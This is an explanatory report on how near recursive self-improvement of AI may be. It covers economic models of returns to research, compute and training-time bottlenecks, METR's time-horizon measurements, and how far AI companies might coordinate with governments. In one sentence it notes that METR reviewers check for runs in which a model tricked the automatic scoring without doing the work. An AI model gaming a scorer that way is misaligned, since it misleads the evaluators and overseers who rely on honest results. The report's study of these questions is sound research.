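# Is recursive self-improvement of AI close, and would AI companies coordinate with governments when it arrives?

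## The two questions and the terms they use

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research, while people do less and less of it. The companies that build the most capable AI models openly aim to automate AI research. This raises two questions, how near RSI is and whether these companies, which compete hard with one another, would coordinate with their rivals and with governments once it was under way. Both answers depend on how the terms are defined. Two people may agree on every fact about today's models, yet one may say that RSI has already started and the other that it is many years off. A company that promises to "coordinate" may mean anything from making a phone call to giving up control of its research.

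A footnote in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" refers only to the structure of the process, which feeds back into itself, whatever machines take part. No program has to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a combination of AI agents, human staff, automated graders and data centres, provided that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for making the next.

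Writers differ on how much of the work AI must do before the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) applies. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) uses it for everything from cases where people still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it, whether the gains grow explosively or quickly fade. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* gives a much narrower definition, under which AI reaches "full" RSI when it can repeatedly help build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance.

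### Good's argument

The idea of recursive self-improvement dates back to at least 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and he expected the first such machine by 2000. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, explained why the improvement would continue. If people build a machine that is better than they are at building machines, it can build one better than itself, and its successor can do the same. The argument assumes that each machine uses this ability and that intelligence can be compared across systems.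 It leaves open how long each step takes and how large each improvement is.

Chalmers separates this from an argument about speed, which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that machines as able as people take over the design of processors. After the first doubling, the designers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the infinite series fits into four years. In practice, physical limits would stop the series. An explosion in speed could happen without one in intelligence, or the reverse.

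Good's version requires a machine that outperforms everyone at everything, while the version debated today requires only AI that can do AI research. It therefore matters what that research consists of.

### How a new model is made

A model begins as an enormous set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict text from a huge collection and adjusts the numbers to reduce its errors. In post-training, the developer gives the model further practice, such as attempting programming or mathematics problems, and reinforces the attempts that succeed. A large training run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include OpenAI and Anthropic staff.

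Much of the labour, though, goes into working out what to change before the next big run. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, breaks the work into more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. It considered sorting the tasks by pretraining and post-training instead, but decided against it because jobs such as writing experiment code would appear under both, and because real training doesn't divide neatly into two stages.

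Someone first has to choose an idea, such as a change to the model's structure that might let it learn more from the same data, and someone has to decide which ideas get computing power (compute). AI can propose and rank ideas. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that allocating compute looks much harder to hand over to AI than coding, because allocation depends on internal politics and on trade-offs between whole research strategies.

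Next, researchers turn the idea into an experiment. They write and debug the code, and collect or generate data. Most of this is software engineering, and a coding agent (an AI system that works through a task with access to files and tools) can take it over. Running the experiment may be as simple as starting the program. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes how, for large experiments, researchers have to spread the job over many machines, watch for signs of failure and step in while it runs. AI can monitor the run day and night, but it cannot supply more chips, and a three-month training run still takes three months unless somebody finds a more efficient way to train.

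The next step is to analyze whether the change helped and whether it would still help in a much larger model. AI can draw the graphs, compare runs and pick out patterns. Changes that pass this step go into the main training run, and evaluators then test the new model for ability and danger. AI can write these tests and grade the answers, but someone must still judge whether the tests measured the right thing. Finally, people decide whether to release the model, hold it back or build a bigger one.

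Most of the resulting gains are small. Hyperdimensional describes AI research as a grind in which staff accumulate modest improvements in structure, data and tooling, with occasional searches for something entirely new. Its example is a hypothetical company with 800 people on the grind and 200 looking for new approaches. AI labour could enlarge both groups, but the results would vary greatly with how many good ideas remain to be found.

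AI replaces people gradually at each step. Epoch AI rates every task from 0 to 5. At 2, a person directs the task and reviews all of it, while AI speeds up parts. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person corrects and approves the result. At 5, AI works end to end with little or no human involvement. "AI R&D automation" is the share of all this work that AI does. As that share rises, the people who remain may spend more of their time checking AI's work. Epoch AI acknowledges that a list of human tasks has a weakness, because future systems might make progress by routes that look nothing like current research.

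### Four claims about self-improvement

People often run together four claims:

1. AI helps with AI research.
2. AI does most AI research.
3. AI progress speeds up as a result.
4. Progress keeps speeding up until AI far exceeds people.

Each is stronger than the one before, and none guarantees the next. A tool can help every researcher every day while people still choose the questions and do most of the difficult work.

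Even when AI does most of the work, progress may not speed up much. Suppose a project spends half its time on writing code and half on waiting for experiments. If AI cuts the coding time to nothing, the project finishes twice as fast, and further improvements in coding can't speed it up any more. It therefore helps to distinguish labour uplift from acceleration of progress. Labour uplift is how many times more work a researcher gets done with AI than without it. Acceleration of progress is how many times faster the models themselves improve than they did in some earlier period, and it is the smaller number.

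A speed-up also doesn't have to continue. One round of improvement might take twelve months, the next eight, and the one after that ten because researchers have used up the easy ideas. Progress would be faster than at the start, but it would have stopped accelerating. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a threshold between ordinary and self-amplifying acceleration, and defines it by the stability of the feedback loop rather than by any particular level of intelligence.

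Sources use these terms inconsistently. Chan, Winter and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. A single large jump in pace could meet that definition. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines it as AI developing more advanced AI "faster and better than the last time", which requires every round to outdo the previous one. This second definition is closer to Good's, and the term is best reserved for self-improvement in which each round comes faster than the last, until AI far exceeds human ability. "Singularity" is used even more loosely. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk said much the same. Axios reported both remarks alongside the observation that the industry had not yet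 achieved full RSI.

Whether recursive self-improvement is close depends on which claim is meant, as two OpenAI milestones that Altman announced in October 2025 show. The first is an "automated research intern", which *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI considers that goal met as of September 2026. The second is an "automated AI researcher", which OpenAI aims to build by March 2028. Fortune (2026) explains that it would set its own research questions, and Harvey (2025) reports in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* that it would handle entire research projects. OpenAI says that this system would still work under human supervision.

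An intern of this kind helps with research, which on Ord's broad definition is enough for RSI to be under way already. But people still choose and define the tasks, so AI does not do most research. If enough copies of the automated researcher worked well enough, AI could do most research, and RSI by that definition could arrive as soon as OpenAI's target date, if the company meets it. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark describes a more demanding end point in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, in which a person tells a system "Make a better version of yourself" and it does so completely autonomously.

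All three definitions describe who does the work, and none specifies a pace. A company could therefore meet all three without settling the claims about acceleration. Anyone who uses RSI to mean an intelligence explosion needs separate reasons to think one is near.

### Who would coordinate, and how far

The second question involves a fairly small cast.

- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT series of models.
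- Anthropic makes the Claude models.
- Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the Gemini models.
- DeepSeek and other Chinese developers compete with all three, and an agreement among American companies would not bind them.
- METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and reviews companies' claims about risk.
- The UK AI Security Institute is the British government's body for testing advanced models.
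- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the US Department of Commerce, is its American counterpart.

Coordination among them can go to four different depths, and a company might willingly accept one while refusing another.

The shallowest form of coordination is telling a government or rivals what is happening, without accepting any limits on what the company does. A company could report how much of its research AI does, how fast its models are improving, and what went wrong. Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to consider making such reports compulsory and standard, because AI companies use their newest systems internally first and outsiders may see none of this. This form of coordination also includes emergency contact. Axios reported that Clark's institute at Anthropic has raised the idea of a crisis line for AI, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

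Submitting to outside checks goes further, because someone else can verify the company's reports. Independent evaluators might test a model before the company uses it for research, or auditors might work inside the company. Chan, Winter and colleagues compare this to American nuclear regulation and bank supervision. A check's usefulness depends on what the checkers may see and whether they may publish it. A company can also give an evaluator information and then ignore the findings.

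Slowing down jointly means that several companies or countries limit how fast their most capable AI advances. They could pause, or cap how much its ability may rise within a given period. Pacing is the broader term for deliberate limits of this kind, including those a company adopts alone. If only one company pauses, competitors can use the time to catch up or pull ahead, so joint slowing usually needs verification, a way for each party to confirm that the others have slowed.

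In the deepest form of coordination, a company hands a government or other public body the final say on whether to train a more capable system or let AI run more of the company's research. This differs from ordinary consultation, in which officials give advice and executives decide. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that badly designed powers could let a government hold back every company except one it favours.

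A company can do any of these things voluntarily or because the law requires it. A promise to support regulation is different because it concerns what the company would accept if other companies had to accept it too.

### Why speed connects the two questions

Coordination takes time, and the time available depends on how fast the self-improvement loop runs. Ord uses "generation time" for the length of one cycle, from one improvement to the next that builds on it. If generation time fell from a year to a month, three new generations of AI would arrive between a company board's quarterly meetings. If AI progressed ten times as fast as it does today, a six-month negotiation between governments would span what is now five years of progress.

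Testing, legislation and diplomacy may not speed up along with AI research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues make this point about institutions in general, and add that rushing can produce poor rules, such as restrictions too broad to enforce. Faster progress can also change what the companies want. A rival a few months behind would face a much larger gap in ability, and Ord expects this to make a winner-take-all contest more likely.

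Chan, Winter and colleagues conclude that governments should prepare their measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. If progress is slow, governments could observe recursive self-improvement before negotiating, but if it is fast, they would have to settle who reports, who inspects and who may order a halt before anyone can show that self-improvement has begun to accelerate.

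## Economic models of whether self-improvement would speed up

Better AI adds research labour, but each new improvement takes more work to find than the last. Self-improvement would keep accelerating only if the first effect outweighs the second. Economists have long studied these effects in ordinary research, and several groups have adapted their equations to AI. Most of these groups study a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI progress keeps accelerating without additional chips. They hold the number of chips fixed because new chips take far longer to produce than new software.

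### The standard model

Let S stand for the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do, and let R stand for all the research effort that has gone into it so far. The standard model, which descends from a 1995 model of economic growth by Charles Jones, links the two:

S = R^r

The exponent r, called the returns to research, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is 2, doubling R makes S four times as high. If r is 0.5, R has to quadruple for S to double.

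Now suppose that AI does all the research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the amount of research done per month is proportional to S. Each doubling of S needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, but twice as many AI researchers do it, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

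| | r = 1.25 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times | the same | 1.19 times |
| First five doublings, in months | 6.0, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0, 3.4 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1, 12.0 |
| Total for five doublings | 23 months | 30 months | 44 months |

With r at 1.25, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before, so even an endless series of doublings would take a finite time, 6 / (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months. In theory, software improves without limit before that date. With r at 0.8, progress slows. After 44 months, software is 32 times better than at the start, and the next doubling takes another 14 months. With r at 1.25, software has doubled about twenty times by month 44, roughly a millionfold gain.

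Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the same logic with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. One researcher spends two months writing two papers, which double efficiency, so the same chips can now run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, it takes them three months. If the one after that needs eighteen, it takes four researchers four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling instead needs only three papers, it takes a month and a half, and if that pattern continues, the doublings get closer and closer together as the end of month eight approaches. The value of r is about 0.6 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second.

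Software progress can be fast even if it slows over time. In Forethought's example, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, which is plausible if huge numbers of AI researchers start work at once. Software then improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. That is perhaps similar to the current yearly gain from software and chips together, and it would come when AI could already do all AI research.

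Software can't improve forever on fixed chips. As it approaches its physical limit, r must fall to zero. Forethought doubts that this limit lies just above the level of the first fully automated researchers, partly because training them will probably take far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which would leave plenty of room to improve efficiency. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, guess that such an explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress at recent rates into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into the same period.

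### Estimates of the returns to research

AI does not yet do all AI research, so researchers estimate r from the years when people did it. If progress has been steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the number of staff at the leading companies grows by a factor of about 2.4. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, which give an r of 1.07. At that value, doubling the total research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of two needed to keep the loop going.

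Forethought compared estimates of r from several fields. Epoch AI estimated an r of about 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. For algorithms in general, Forethought compared efficiency gains of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates, which gives an r of 4. It argued that these figures leave out entirely new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training, and that accounting for each could double r. This led to a best guess of 1 to 4. Both adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and without them most of the figures for AI are fairly close to 1.

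*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for language models using two measures of research effort, and the results fall on opposite sides of the threshold of 1. Counting published papers on language processing and deep learning gives an r of 1.89. The other measure combines OpenAI's staff and compute since late 2022. Efficiency grew at a rate of about 1.1 and this combined input at about 1.15, which puts r just below 1.

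Tadepalli collects the published estimates, including one for computer chess by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho from 2024.

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | several, with upward adjustments | none | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
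| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | several AI efficiency measures | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The estimates could also be too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill point out that researchers developing language models borrowed important ideas from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the effort behind the models. If the missing effort grew more slowly than the effort they counted, the true r is higher than their estimate. For output, they had only one average growth rate and had to assume constant progress.

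They also doubt that the model applies to an intelligence explosion. Jones wrote it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply research labour many times within a few years. The equation doesn't limit how much work can happen in parallel, so with enough AI researchers it would allow unlimited progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers have to wait for one experiment to finish before designing the next.

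### More AI researchers and better ones

The standard model treats enough weak researchers as equal to one brilliant one. In Tadepalli's example, this means that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and splits progress into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much work a chip does on tasks that AI can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all.

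An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow. Efficiency and capability therefore each have their own r, and both values have to exceed 1.

Tadepalli estimates r for capability using METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Judging by how long people took on METR's test tasks, each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of the growth to software and the rest to compute, and gets an r of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. The 60% figure rests on just fifteen tasks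 that took people more than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours, so it is a weak guide to research projects that last for weeks.

Efficiency, at 1.07, looks like the condition more likely to fail. Tadepalli varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges in 200,000 simulations, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on how the ranges were chosen. The simulations also show that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than everything else together. The model leaves out AI with better research judgement than any human, which would favour an explosion, and the compute that experiments need, which could prevent one.

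### Whether a shortage of compute would stop the loop

All the estimates so far assume that research effort grows in step with the number of AI researchers. Those researchers also have to test their ideas, and a hundred times as many of them may end up queuing for the same chips. A common formula for combining two inputs makes the problem precise:

effort = (0.5·L^p + 0.5·K^p)^(1/p)

Here L is research labour, K is compute for experiments, and p sets how easily labour can replace compute. If L and K both start at 1, so does effort. The table shows what happens when K stays at 1 and L rises to 100.

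| p | Effort when L = 100 | Ceiling on effort, however large L becomes |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.98 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 5.99 | 32 |
| close to 0 | 10 | none |
| 0.5 | 30.25 | none |

If p is negative, effort has a ceiling. Near that ceiling, new research arrives at a constant rate and each doubling of software takes longer than the last, whatever the value of r. When p is close to 0, there is no ceiling, but effort grows only with the square root of labour, which halves the effective r. Ho and Whitfill think companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute, which would cut the effective r to a third of its original value. Their estimate for language models would then fall from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other central estimates would drop below 1.

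Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to infer from companies' purchases how replaceable compute is. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering 27 company-years. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that decade, and a company that responded by buying far more compute per employee can evidently substitute between compute and labour. They express the result as an elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − p). Labour can replace compute without any ceiling if the elasticity is above 1, but not if it is below 1.

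Measuring compute in raw operations gave an estimate of 2.58, which leaves an explosion possible. The estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when compute was measured in frontier experiments. This measure is the number of training runs as large as the company's main ones that its research chips could handle. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

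The results differ because the price of compute depends on the unit used to measure it. A raw operation became much cheaper relative to labour, and companies moved their spending towards compute, as they would if it could easily replace staff. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of one frontier experiment rose faster than salaries. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, as they would if they couldn't do without them.

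Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. The raw-operations version uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and it did. The frontier-experiments version has a serious data problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it equalled a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, although this version depends on how that number changes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate, that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. It calls the earlier findings inconclusive, and Whitfill and Wu are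 among its co-authors.

The main reply to the compute objection is that AI researchers would find more efficient algorithms, so that each experiment needs less compute. Forethought gives the example that if a model the size of GPT-3 could be trained on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. But the same algorithms also improve the largest models, so, as Whitfill and Wu note, they do not increase the number of experiments a company can run at the frontier. The reply therefore works only if smaller experiments are good enough, which they sometimes are. OpenAI, for example, predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But for compute to stop limiting progress, AI would have to keep getting better at this kind of extrapolation.

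Plentiful AI labour might make up for fixed hardware by catching bugs before an experiment starts, choosing experiments more carefully and stopping each one as soon as the result is clear. Research could also move towards methods that need little compute, such as better prompts and software tools around a model. Forethought still lowers its estimate of r from 1–4 to 0.5–2 to allow for fixed hardware, which puts the threshold well inside the range.

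### Improvements that work only at larger scale

Small experiments can replace large ones to a greater extent if an algorithmic improvement brings the same benefit at every model size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reviews evidence that the benefits of many of the most important improvements vary with size. Much of this evidence comes from a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of model to see how much compute each innovation had saved.

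The study's most striking example is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. At about 10^15 operations of training compute, it was about six times as efficient as the design it replaced. At 10^17 it was 28 times as efficient, and the study extrapolates to about 91 times at the scale of the original 2017 Transformer. A researcher with only enough compute for the smallest test would have seen a useful improvement but badly underestimated the gain at larger scales.

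This means that much of the past progress would not have happened on fixed chips. The study estimates that training efficiency rose about 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 with compute growing as it actually did, but would have risen only 155-fold with compute held at 10^18 operations. The Transformer alone accounts for nearly all of that 155-fold gain. Holding compute fixed lengthens the doubling time for efficiency from about seven months to about thirteen. This roughly halves the growth rate of efficiency and any estimate of r that depends on it, so Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 would fall to about 0.95.

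Tadepalli also includes an even lower efficiency estimate from the same research group. This estimate counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale, which made models about 2.6 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or roughly 9% a year. That rate alone would imply an r of about 0.1. This is probably too pessimistic as a forecast, because a company with a very large, fixed stock of chips could still discover methods that work especially well at that scale.

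The same point is also a reply to the objection, because if each level of compute makes different improvements possible, past progress is a poor guide to how many remain to be found at a level nobody has explored. In its notes, Forethought considers an intelligence explosion that begins when training runs reach 10^32 operations. AI systems doing research might then find many improvements that did nothing at 10^27. But human researchers may have been picking the easiest improvements each time compute grew, and the easy ones would run out if the stock of chips stayed fixed.

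Most of the hard evidence for scale-dependence also concerns pretraining, where it is easiest to measure, but much recent progress has come from post-training on problems with checkable answers. Small models gain little from this post-training, which suggests that its benefits depend on scale too, but nobody has measured how they change with compute. Scale-dependence therefore weakens the case for using past values of r, and could support either side.

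### The time it takes to train

Training time sets a further limit, because a large training run can take three months. In the example with r at 1.25, the sixth doubling of software also takes about three months. From then on, less than two years after the start, the equation implies faster improvements than companies can currently build the models to deliver.

Forethought replies that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If algorithms became thirty times as efficient, a company could train a model in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to make it more capable. Some improvements, such as better tools around an existing model, don't need a long training run.

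This would postpone the problem but, as Ord shows, could not remove it entirely. For software to improve without limit by a fixed date, such as month 46, the time each cycle of the loop takes has to shrink towards zero. If a cycle always takes at least some minimum time, even a day, software cannot improve without limit by any fixed date. Progress could still be faster than any steady exponential growth, so an explosion in the ordinary sense remains possible. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their forecasting model to include the training needed to apply new software, and the forecast chance of a very fast takeoff fell.

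### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities: how much a rise in AI ability increases research effort, how much that effort improves algorithms, and how much those improvements raise the ability of the next model. If the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates by itself. This lets them avoid choosing a formula for how labour and compute combine.

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. They estimate from existing data that AI self-improvement would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Using companies' reports of how much faster their engineers work, they put the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. That is too small for self-sustaining acceleration, though it has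 been rising. The estimate is rough, and the companies' reports are hard to verify.

The fixed-chip models also leave out revenue. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips. This second loop is slower, but it makes acceleration more likely. But an acceleration could also start and then stop. AI may become very good at tuning the code that runs on chips, where a quick test shows whether a change worked, but stay poor at designing new kinds of model, where tests are slow and expensive. If the code already gets 50% of the possible performance from a chip, AI can at most double that performance. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors judge that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

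### Davidson's three stages

In November 2026 METR reported that progress at Anthropic had sped up roughly twofold, and its best guess was that AI had caused most of the change. This gave the models something to explain that none of their historical data contained. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages and asks what the finding changes at each:

1. More capable models supply more research labour.
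2. More labour produces more total research effort.
3. More effort produces more capable models.

Davidson revises his view most on how much labour better models supply. Over the period that METR studied, quality-adjusted research labour at Anthropic rose quickly, while capability scores rose by about two years' worth of progress. He would have expected such an increase in labour to require much more progress in capabilities.

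He changes his mind only slightly on whether labour turns into effort, which is where the compute objection applies. Progress sped up at Anthropic although growth in training compute did not, which counts against the most extreme version of the objection, that extra labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. Davidson finds a milder version more plausible, in which compute caps progress at several times today's pace. A twofold speed-up does not test that version. In the formula for effort, labour can at most roughly double effort when p is −1, but when p is −0.2 the ceiling is 32 times, so a doubling is only an early step. The finding does not settle the worry about scale either, because Anthropic's training compute kept growing throughout. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic removed the analysis of several specific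 bottlenecks from the public version.

The parameter r describes the last stage, and Davidson has become a little more optimistic about the returns to research. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. If progress became easier, the same effort now produces more of it. Sceptics who accept that progress has sped up but doubt that AI supplied the labour have to believe that research is more productive than before, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew much faster.

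Davidson now considers an intelligence explosion more likely, but thinks it "could still go either way". He seems less confident of one than the forecasters at the AI Futures Project. He adds that full automation of AI research would make progress much faster than it is today, even if the self-improvement loop never accelerated.

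## Tests of AI systems on research and engineering tasks

The economic models depend on how much research work AI can do. Tadepalli's capability estimate relied on METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of this. METR has also tested whether AI makes programmers faster and whether it can do research that has no single right answer. AI does far better on tasks where a computer program can check the result.

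### How METR measures the time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, wanted one scale for comparing models released years apart. Most benchmarks cover a narrow range of difficulty, so within a few years models go from failing almost every question to passing almost every one. METR's tasks take humans anywhere from a few seconds to many hours. In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a METR researcher gives examples. An easy task, which GPT-2 (2019) could do, is to say which of several files probably contains a password. A medium one is to write a short script that processes a table of data, which takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. One of the hardest is to repair a neural network whose embeddings (the numbers that represent its inputs) have been scrambled. Machine-learning engineers need about eight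 hours to do decently on tasks like that.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains METR's procedure. METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates. Each model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the automatic scoring without doing the work.

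Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts success from human working time:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is four hours and b is 1. The model then has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a sixteen-hour task, so its 80% time horizon is one hour. Its 99% time horizon would be less than two and a half minutes. METR doesn't report that figure, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks.

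A four-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. The AI's chance of success also varies among four-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours. When METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 had always passed about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

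The human timings also come from people who are new to the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and thinks professionals who already know the code would usually be faster. An AI with an eight-hour time horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

### The trend, and why the tasks ran out

The original paper estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at around 50 minutes and found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and measured many of the models again. The doubling time was still about seven months over the whole period, but only 89 days for models released since 2024. Tadepalli used a doubling time of 131 days, which covers the period since 2023.

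Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for it. The table combines this estimate with the January figures.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
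| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last interval is so wide because METR was running out of difficult tasks. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on the model's ability, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

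Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, noticed that Opus 4.6 was well above the trend for the 50% time horizon in early 2026 but close to the trend for the 80% time horizon. One explanation is that noise had inflated the 50% figure, which some METR staff also suspected. The post predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already spending a large share of their compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks during post-training. Results on METR's next set of tasks showed no slowdown yet.

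### METR's November 2026 update

On November 20, 2026, METR published new results for publicly available models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers focused on abilities that could speed up AI research. They added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks.

The exponential trend continued on the longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If this tenfold yearly growth continued, models would be finishing ten-week tasks by late 2027. In January, Cotra had expected a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and gave only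 a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

The models did much worse on tasks that required judgement. In one, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first failure matters more for self-improvement, because designing tests is part of making a new model. Without useful tests, a company can't tell whether a change has made its AI better, so it can't easily let that AI make the next change.

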